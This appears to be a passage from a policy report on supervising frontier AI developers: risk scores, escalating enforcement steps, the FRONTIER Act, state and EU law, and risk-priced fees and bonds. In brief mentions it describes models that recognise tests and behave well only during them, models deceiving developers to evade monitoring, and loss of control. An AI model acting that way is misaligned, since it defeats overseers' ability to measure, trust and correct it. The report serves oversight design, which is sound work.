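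The testing score can also be manipulated. Model X's developer could make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, without involving anyone new. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests, which would help if someone independent decided what counted as a repeat. The robustness score would be misleading for any model that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them. To limit manipulation, Mehta would also require standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, modelled on the output floor for banks, and would give outside auditors the right to check the scores.

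For the industry as a whole, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index. It would track how fast the leading developers' combined ECAR is rising, how many models have crossed dangerous-capability thresholds, and how fast AI agents are improving on standard tests. Requirements would tighten when the index rose and relax when it fell. The index is modeled on an international banking indicator that compares credit with the size of the economy. Like that indicator, it would not bind the supervisor, who would have to respond publicly but could decide to do nothing.

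Mehta scores each developer's autonomy relative to the leader, which could hide the surge that the index should detect. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous in the same quarter, their scores and combined ECAR would not change. The agent tests might reveal the increase, so they may be the more important part of the index. A fixed scale would avoid the problem, but someone would have to keep extending it.

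### Where the comparison with capital fails

Mehta lists four ways AI differs from banking. Capability does not appear on a balance sheet, so an auditor cannot check that the figures add up. No market continually reprices a developer's risk as lenders reprice a bank's. AI capabilities can surge within weeks or quarters, whereas credit booms take years. AI also has no equivalent of a central bank that can supply emergency money after the safeguards fail. Mehta concedes that the three scores are estimates built on estimates and could give false assurance, and says a pilot should test them before anyone relies on them.

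Another difference is that bank supervisors can learn from a long record of bank failures. The FDIC could test its premium categories against years of failures, and GAO could compare hundreds of failed banks with thousands of survivors to work out which early warnings had been useful. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and none has yet caused the kind of catastrophe the triggers are meant to prevent.

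That clean record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If ten developers had each operated for five years without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent a year for each of them, by the same reasoning as for the failed attacks on a safeguard. At that rate, there would be a 45 percent chance every year that at least one of the ten suffered a catastrophe. A few disasters would not be enough to show that a trigger worked, either. If the trigger had given warning of all three catastrophes that occurred, it might still miss more than 60 percent of such events in the long run. All these calculations assume that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely while capabilities double every few months.

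Supervisors could learn more quickly from minor incidents, which are common enough to count. Nobody knows whether minor incidents predict major ones, and finding out would require a record of major ones. Some triggers do not need that record. A supervisor does not have to estimate the chance of disaster to establish that a developer skipped a promised test, left a tenth of its chips out of its log or refused to let an examiner see an internal model.

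## Which compulsory steps could follow, and which exist in law?

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a supervisor to restrict a frontier developer once a measured danger reaches a set level. Three US states require disclosure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer withdraw a model, but it does not have to. A bill before Congress would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, but it provides for very little between a critical report and a suspension, a gap Congress tried to fill for banks in 1991.

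### An illustrative ladder

The table translates the banking measures into five steps for a frontier developer. It is only an illustration, and no government has adopted it.

| Step | Nearest banking measure | What it would achieve | When it would come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine reporting on tests, internal use, security and incidents | Regular accounts and annual examinations | The supervisor sees a problem while the developer still has choices | The developer never looked for the problem, or it grew between reports |
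| 2. Corrective plan, with closer examination | Capital restoration plan | The developer commits to dated repairs that an outsider can check | Models improve faster than the repairs |
| 3. Limits on new training, internal use or wider access | Limits on growth and new business | The danger stops growing while the developer makes repairs | The training run is over, or the model already has wide access |
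| 4. Suspension of a model | Order to end a risky activity | Customers and the developer's own staff and agents lose the model | Someone outside the company has the weights |
| 5. Outside custody of weights and systems | Receiver or conservator | Control passes from a developer that cannot or will not obey | Copies exist elsewhere |

The banking timetable would be too slow for the corrective plan. It gives the bank 45 days to submit its plan and the supervisor about 60 to answer. In those 105 days, AI time horizons would nearly double at the rate METR reported in November 2026.

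Limits on training, use and access each cover only part of the danger. A supervisor might bar a developer from starting a larger training run, remove an internal agent's network access, or cap the number of customers for a new feature. But the training ban would not restrict models already trained, and the customer cap would not restrict agents the developer uses internally.

Suspension works well for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. It is nearly useless once the weights are public, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can keep running the model. A supervisor who wants to prevent this has to act before the weights are released, at one of the lower steps.

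Outside custody is the hardest step to borrow from banking. The FDIC can often sell a failed bank to another bank over a weekend. A custodian of an AI developer would have to guard the weights, decide which services to keep running for customers who depend on them, and understand the safeguards well enough not to break them. The people who know how to do these things are the developer's own staff. Custody would make most sense if a developer defied a suspension or had lost control of its own systems, but even then it would give another party access to the weights. None of the laws and proposals discussed below provides for it.

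### Company frameworks as voluntary triggers

The companies' own safety frameworks come closest to an automatic restriction. Most of the frameworks METR counted include conditions for halting development, which belongs on the third step of the ladder or higher. But a company can change its conditions. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training whenever its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. The 2026 revision replaced the pause commitments with roadmaps and risk reports, as Mehta notes. That change moved Anthropic's commitment from the third step to the first.

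That change has a reasonable defence. A developer that pauses alone may let less careful rivals overtake it, which would badly hurt the company and might not make anyone safer. The same argument supports a trigger that binds every developer at once, which only a government can impose. Banks are already bound this way, and a bank about to fall below its minimum capital ratio cannot lower the minimum itself.

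### What state and European laws add

Laws in California, New York and Illinois provide the first step of the ladder. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours.

The state laws also make a voluntary trigger binding for as long as the developer leaves it in its published framework. A large developer in California has to follow the framework it publishes, and New York will require the same. If the developer promises in its framework to halt at some level of capability but carries on, the state can seek a penalty. California lets the developer rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI objects that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate.

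The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding, much like a corrective plan.

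The Act therefore has some version of the first four steps. But the Commission may choose any or none of them, and no measurement or deadline requires it to act. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a dangerous model in internal use until that model is released.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the House in July 2026 with four cosponsors. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the ones below it.

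| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; hire an outside auditor every year; summarize the risks of internal use, normally every three months; register |
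| Very large | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A critical safety incident can occur without any harm. Unauthorized access to the weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring all qualify. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

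A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of this. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to take account of better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

The spending tests do not make up for this, because a company counts as large or very large only if it is already a frontier developer. A company could spend $10 billion and owe nothing if all its models stayed below 10^26 operations. The emergency power likewise covers only models above the threshold, plus some models derived from one already under an order. According to figures Kaplan published for Anthropic in December 2026, most of the Claude models released that year fall below the threshold. Under this bill, the Secretary could not have suspended those models, however dangerous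 they proved to be.

### Between a report and a suspension

The very large tier has the most elaborate procedure. If, for example, a verifier reports on April 1 that a developer's safeguards are deficient and recommends repairs, the developer must describe by April 15 what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has until April 22 to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer has until May 1 to send the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion.

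The bill prescribes no next step if the opinion is that the repairs are inadequate. A developer that withholds access or misses a report can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not clearly require it to carry out the verifier's recommendations. Regulation might fill the gap, because the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", although that clause appears among the rules for licensing verifiers. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, so the bill provides for closer examination and part of a corrective plan.

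The verifier's standard is also hard to turn into a trigger. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 400, the expected harm is $25 billion and it fails. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

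The bill contains compulsory consequences, but they are oddly placed. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have unacceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must also refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to act on the referral. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The penalty for violating that ban is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

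The frameworks are probably the best place to add a middle step. The bill requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce this. It also has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the frameworks' contents. If those requirements included conditions for limiting training or internal use, a court could hold the developer to them. As drafted, the bill requires a framework to explain how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally, but not to name any condition under which the developer would stop. A developer could also delete such a condition and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

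### How an emergency suspension would work

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while specified safeguards are missing. The Secretary could therefore impose a restriction as mild as the third step of the ladder, but only after making the same finding that would justify shutting the model down.

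The definitions determine how early that finding could come. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These kinds include a model helping with biological or cyber weapons and a model evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could still be some way off. A court might well read the phrase more narrowly.

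The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. If the Secretary serves the order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by April 10. The provisional order lapses by April 15, so the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order by then. A final order issued that day would last until July 14, and the Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time with a new finding.

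The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Unless it raises a constitutional claim, it cannot challenge the provisional order before the final one, so a model could be switched off for six weeks before a judge considers whether the evidence was good enough. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

Anyone who breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the penalty. Willful violations can also bring up to ten years in prison, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

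An order under Section 8 could not undo a release of weights, because it binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not unconnected people who have already downloaded the model. Before releasing weights, a developer would not need anyone's approval. It would at most have to publish a report on the risks, which it could do on the day of release.

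The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Those subjects cover most of what the three state laws do. ARI would instead let compliance with a federal rule count as compliance with a state rule only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on July 23, with no further action listed as of September. In August one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer,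 but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Two other designs

ARI's August 2026 blueprint comes closer to a compulsory trigger. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's framework. Each framework would have to state which test results or model behavior require the developer to respond, and which require it to stop. The regulator could tighten the standards in each review but could not reduce the margin of safety. Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

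If someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI thinks the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is over. Under a similar default for banks in Section 38, an undercapitalized bank may not grow its assets until the supervisor accepts its plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer carries on during the dispute. ARI's default would remove the developer's incentive to drag out a dispute, but it needs limits on who can start one and how long it can last. ARI's blueprint sets neither limit, so a single stubborn examiner could stop a sound developer for months.

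A third design might have gone to California voters. Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), filed as initiative 25-0034, would have created a state commission with power to delay a developer's "capability expansions", which included large increases in training compute, more autonomy, weaker safeguards and the release of weights.

The measure would have let companies that matched the best practices of any rival of similar size earn a one-year certificate, after which they would have had to give only 14 days' notice of an expansion. Other companies would have had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could have delayed their expansions for up to 180 days. Registration fees and annual assessments on the companies would have paid for the commission. In *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the California Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the measure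 would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year and warned that companies might change their investment in California in response.

The power to delay is a third step, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. But the commission could use it only if a certified company had shown that better protection was feasible, and it could never delay the whole industry. If every developer had the same weak defence against theft, the commission could delay none of them for it. A bank's capital threshold, by contrast, stays the same when other banks are weak too. The initiative also let an expansion go ahead if the commission missed its deadline, so an understaffed commission would have approved expansions by default.

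The initiative never reached the voters. It needed 546,651 signatures by August 3, 2026, according to the California Secretary of State. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Alexander Oldham, who wrote the initiative without a lawyer and with some help from chatbots, dropped it months before that deadline, after OpenAI complained to the state's campaign-ethics agency. A related initiative would have required some developers to get a state board's approval before materially expanding their technology's capabilities, but it failed on August 14, according to the California Secretary of State.

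The three proposals differ most in how long an official could stop a model without persuading anyone else.

| Emergency orders | FRONTIER Act | ARI | Oldham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues them | Secretary of Commerce | Senior federal officials named in the statute | State commission |
| Length of first order | Up to 45 days | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court to extend it | 14 days |
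| How it continues | New written finding by the Secretary, 90 days at a time | Court finds substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Commission holds a hearing and extends it for up to 60 days |

ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases. The blueprint gives no examples, and ARI is arguing for a statute to replace the practice, so the claim needs better evidence. If it is true, US developers already face something like the fourth step without any of these procedures, and with no published trigger or fixed route of appeal. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still try to justify a block on other grounds.

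### Fixed steps or discretion

Fixed rules can go out of date very quickly, as Wills argues. For example, Initiative 25-0034 would have treated a 20 percent improvement on any of four named benchmarks as one sign of a capability expansion until its commission wrote better rules. A model that already scores 85 percent on a test cannot improve by 20 percent, because that would take it to 102 percent, so the rule would have stopped working for the strongest models first.

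The same test score can also mean different levels of danger. A model that can help design a pathogen is less dangerous on an isolated research computer than in a product with millions of users, but a rule tied to the score would treat the two alike. And suspending a model might give the lead to a rival with weaker safeguards, or deprive customers of a model they use to defend their networks. A supervisor with discretion can weigh all this.

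A false alarm would also be expensive. A developer that only just qualifies as very large, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, would lose about $205 million in sales if a provisional order shut down its only product for 45 days, while its competitors kept improving.

These are good arguments against an automatic suspension but much weaker ones against an automatic request for a plan. The banking agencies made similar arguments in 1991, and the record since then suggests that supervisors usually wait when the rules allow it.

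Section 38 offers a compromise in its presumed measures, which a supervisor must either take or justify leaving out. An AI law could make reporting and corrective plans automatic, presume limits on training or access, and let a named official decide on suspension and custody. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, a verifier's opinion that repairs are inadequate could require the Under Secretary either to limit wider access to the model within 14 days or to publish the reasons for not doing so. The Under Secretary would still make the final decision but could no longer delay it unnoticed.

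### What the courts would allow

In the United States, the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how automatic an order can be. Courts weigh what the company stands to lose, the chance of a mistake and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the government's need to act quickly. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits.

Bank supervisors have had wide discretion under such standards. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court let a regulator take over a savings and loan association first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Court called the procedure drastic but accepted it, partly because banking had long worked that way and a public investigation might destroy an institution's credit. AI developers have no such history of close supervision and do not depend on a government charter or deposit insurance, so a court might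 require more of the government before letting it take control of their systems.

A later case, *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), is more favorable to triggers. The Court upheld the suspension of a bank president without a prior hearing after a grand jury had indicted him. He could get a hearing within 30 days and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The indictment mattered because an independent body had already found probable cause, which made an arbitrary suspension less likely. An independent verifier's finding might serve a similar purpose for AI, though courts are wary of private organizations that exercise government power. Both the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint leave the binding decision to officials.

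An order against publishing weights could face a further challenge under the First Amendment, if a developer persuades a court that publication is speech. The FRONTIER Act expressly leaves constitutional claims open, even against provisional orders.

Automatic orders are easiest to defend when the trigger is a factual claim that the developer could quickly disprove if it were wrong. It takes little time to establish whether a developer filed a report, ran a promised test or let an examiner in. Deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of catastrophe could take months of expert evidence, and the government would have to justify keeping the model shut off during that time.

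## How could fees on AI developers reflect the risk they create?

A risk-priced fee, unlike an order to suspend a model, lets the developer continue its work. Nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe even roughly, so nobody can set an accurate fee. A rough fee could still give developers a reason to adopt safeguards that an outsider can check.

### A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes

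Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $50 million a year. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other 95 percent of the harm.

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but whether the developer buys it depends on how much the developer itself would save.

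| What the developer faces | Yearly cost without the safeguard | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| A fully risk-priced fee, in place of liability | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| A levy of 0.5 percent on revenue of $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |

The safeguard is worth buying only under the risk-priced fee. Even the $25 million under liability is a high estimate, because it assumes that a court would always hold the developer responsible.

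Private insurance would cover only a small part of the losses from an AI catastrophe. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported coverage at roughly $300 million and finds that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. By comparison, Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage.

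Courts could try to close the gap by awarding punitive damages when a small AI accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this might violate due process, that some disasters may happen without a smaller accident first, and that juries' estimates of the larger risk would vary widely. Developers might also decide that spending on lawyers protects them more reliably than spending on safety.

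### A government indemnity with a price

Trout proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophe and charge them in advance. Anyone who trains a model above a threshold of effective compute (the number of operations multiplied by a factor for better algorithms) would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would put a value on the damage from each kind of disaster, and the probabilities would come from a survey of experts, including the developers.

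Nobody can check an expert's answer about a disaster that has not happened, so Trout would set experts' pay using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns money if it is more common than the group predicted.

This rewards honesty because people treat their own evidence as a clue to what others have seen. Suppose a planned model seems equally likely at first to be dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous, 70 percent of experts will have noticed a warning sign, compared with 30 percent if it is safe. An expert who has noticed the sign thinks the model is 70 percent likely to be dangerous, and expects 58 percent of the others to have noticed it too. An expert who has not noticed it expects 42 percent of the others to have done so.

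If the model is dangerous and everyone is honest, 70 percent will answer yes, although the average prediction was only about 53 percent. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share (a geometric average). An expert who has noticed the sign can therefore expect these scores:

| Answer | If the model is dangerous | If it is safe | Average, given a 70 percent chance of danger |
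|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.28 | −0.43 | +0.07 |
| No | −0.43 | +0.28 | −0.22 |

An expert who has noticed the sign does better by saying so, and one who has not does better by admitting that. Experts also receive a separate score for accurate predictions. But the method works only if each expert believes that most of the others will be honest, so Trout would ensure that independent experts heavily outnumber developers.

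A developer has an incentive to understate the risk, because that lowers its own fee. Suppose the agency averages 100 answers, and every respondent believes the risk is 0.1 percent. If one developer says zero, the average falls to 0.099 percent and the fee on a $1 trillion risk falls by $10 million. Trout suggests that the agency could either raise the payments until honesty is worth more than the saving, or ignore a developer's answers when it sets that developer's own fee. The second option looks much cheaper, since the first would require paying more than $10 million for one answer in this example.

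Under the cheaper option, developers could still agree to understate the risk for each other's benefit. Trout argues that each would be tempted to break the agreement, because doing so would raise its rivals' fees. Trout also proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. The chance to raise a rival's fees could also lead a developer to exaggerate the danger of that rival's model.

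The survey can be wrong even if every expert answers honestly, because the method rewards sincere answers whether or not they are accurate. If most experts share a mistaken belief, the fee will reflect it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

A fee based only on effective compute would also give no discount for the $200 million safeguard. Trout criticizes the indemnity fees that the US government charged nuclear plants, which had the same defect. Each fee was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could lower it only by designing a smaller plant. Trout does refer to individual fees, so the survey could ask about each developer's own precautions, but the experts would need to know what those precautions were.

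Trout recommends spending the money on safety research, which developers underfund because their rivals benefit from it too. Developers would contribute to projects they chose, and the program would add money using a formula called quadratic financing. Each project would receive, in total, the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which the program would add $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the program would add nothing. Public money would therefore go to research that several developers want, provided that nobody disguised one contribution as several.

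### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes collecting money from developers only after a catastrophe. If a developer could not pay for the harm it caused, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each was. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims owed by an insurer that fails. Friedman likens the formula for dividing the bill to the FDIC's, but collecting the money afterward is closer to the special charge that other banks paid after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

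If one of five developers worth $50 billion each causes $150 billion of harm, it pays $50 billion and goes bankrupt, and the other four owe the remaining $100 billion. If three of those four are equally risky and the fourth is half as risky, the three pay $28.6 billion each and the fourth pays $14.3 billion. Each developer has a reason to become safer and to monitor the others. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps set up a joint insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done.

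The scheme is weaker against a $1 trillion disaster, which would bankrupt all five however they divided the bill. The safeguard would then save each of them $25 million a year, the same amount its owner saved before. Even if all five shared the cost, they would not spend $200 million to save $125 million. The industry would have to be worth at least $400 billion for the safeguard to pay for itself. The real industry, which includes Google's parent company, is worth far more than that. But an AI disaster would probably also cause AI companies' shares to collapse, just when the survivors had to pay.

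Friedman would estimate riskiness from figures such as compute, parameter count, and AI revenue. None of these figures reflects a developer's safeguards, so the formula would also have to measure safeguards in order to reward them. The scheme also depends on courts holding developers liable, as Friedman concedes.

The main objection is that sharing the cost among developers creates moral hazard. Friedman answers that rivals should pay only once the developer responsible has nothing left. Developers that cannot pay for all the harm they cause already leave part of the cost to the public, and the scheme would move that part to companies that are better able to watch one another. Friedman worries that bankruptcy could destroy a developer that was close to a safety breakthrough, or put its technology in worse hands. Having rivals pay before the developer runs out of money would avoid this, and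 the developer could then repay them over time.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. The investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it as collateral, and receive a high yearly payment. If the specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which helps pay for the damage.

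AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue such bonds, and suggests that regulators could make them compulsory. Each developer would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge based on its score in an independent safety index. The article assumes that investors would lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that amount on top, which makes the yearly payment 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral.

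That would cover at most 0.05 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. The incentive is small too. If a developer's bond had $100 million of collateral and a better safety score cut its rate from 14 to 10 percent, the developer would save $4 million a year. With the same rate cut, the bond would need $5 billion of collateral for the yearly saving to match the cost of the $200 million safeguard. The whole market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers.

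Defining a disaster is also difficult. A bond that paid only after a court awarded damages would pay accurately but slowly. One that paid after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set limit, would pay faster but might pay for the wrong event. A bond could also pay when losses across the industry reached a set level, but then a careful developer's bond could pay out because of a careless developer.

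In a related design, often called an AI risk bond, each developer would write its own definition of the disaster, and investors would demand more interest if the definition was vague. But investors want their money back, so they would charge the least interest for a definition so narrow that almost no event would meet it. Victims need a broad definition, so a regulator would probably have to set the terms.

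AI catastrophe bonds would also be less attractive than hurricane bonds because an AI disaster would probably hit the stock market too. AI Frontiers replies that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. It argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That might be so, but investors may also avoid a bond because they cannot judge its risk.

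### Fees that only pay for supervision

The fees that governments and companies have come closest to adopting are not designed to reflect risk. In July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Hassabis, proposed a US standards body, funded mostly by the industry, to test frontier models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage industry it oversees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

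The Trump administration considered a similar plan that month. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the new regulator would have reported to the SEC, but it was unclear who would pay for it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to set up their own body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). There was no sign of a launch by early December.

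At the end of September, six companies instead signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding" but that it has no enforcement mechanism.

A private body could not easily charge AI developers for risk, because a developer that disliked its fee could leave. FINRA can collect fees because US law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea of a private body for AI (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Making membership compulsory would probably require a new law, because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies (Fortune, 2026).

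Industry funding also creates a conflict of interest if developers can threaten to withhold the money. Three researchers made this criticism of Hassabis's plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), they warned that a badly designed body would become the industry's own certification department. New York's fee is less exposed to this problem because it is compulsory.

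A levy on revenue is easy to collect and audit. An abandoned California initiative would have charged up to 0.5 percent of a company's revenue in the state. But under a revenue levy, a developer pays little for a dangerous model it uses only internally, because that model has no sales of its own.

A flat levy can still reduce risk by paying for things like examiners, whom ARI's blueprint would support from a dedicated fund. If five developers each paid $20 million for a supervisor with the power to require safeguards, the supervisor could order a developer to adopt the $200 million safeguard. It would only need to know that the chance of disaster was high enough to justify the cost, not that it was 0.1 percent.

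### When nobody knows the chance

The example assumes a yearly chance of exactly 0.1 percent. If the chance could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent, the highest possible fee is 100 times the lowest.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Full fee | Saved on the fee by the safeguard | Saved on expected liability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 million | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $500 million | $25 million |
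| 1% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $250 million |

For society, the safeguard is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.04 percent. Under liability alone, the developer would buy it only if it thought the chance was above 0.8 percent. A fee based on 0.1 percent would therefore lead the developer to the right decision about this safeguard even if the true chance were 0.05 or 0.5 percent.

When the regulator's mistake falls outside that range and the safeguard is fairly cheap, charging too much is usually better than charging too little. If the true chance is 0.01 percent and the regulator sets the fee as if it were 0.1 percent, the developer spends $200 million to prevent $50 million of expected harm, wasting $150 million a year. If the true chance is 1 percent and the regulator sets the fee as if it were 0.01 percent, the fee gives the developer no reason to spend $200 million on a safeguard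 that would prevent $5 billion of expected harm.

Charging too little could be worse than having no program if the government also takes over the developer's liability. If the true chance were 1 percent, a well-informed developer would buy the safeguard to protect its own $50 billion. But with an indemnity priced at 0.01 percent, the safeguard would save it only $50 million in fees, so it would have no financial reason to buy it.

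The total fee is harder to get right. A charge of $10 billion a year would take a fifth of the developer's value and probably close it. That may be the right result if the chance is 1 percent, but not if it is 0.01 percent. A regulator could rely less on one estimate by setting a moderate fee with a large discount for specific safeguards. If the developer paid $400 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it, the $300 million saving would be enough to make it buy the safeguard, and neither fee would ruin it.

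A fee discount should depend on something an examiner can verify, such as how much a developer monitors its AI agents' activity or whether it has fixed the flaws found in its last security audit. Developers will adopt whatever earns the discount, even if it does little for safety, much as German banks produced lower risk estimates when those estimates reduced their capital requirements. The regulator would have to revise the list of qualifying safeguards often and check whether they still worked.

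Insurers have sometimes priced unfamiliar risks well. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. The insurers were right to within an order of magnitude. For a potential $1 trillion loss from AI, those two rates would give yearly fees of $2.5 billion and $50 million, and only the higher fee would make the safeguard worth buying.

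Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that even crude premiums would discourage excessive activity, because a developer would pay more as it did more. Testers can also attack a live AI model cheaply, which they could not do with a nuclear reactor. But developers replace their models within months, much faster than reactors change, and Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to keep up.

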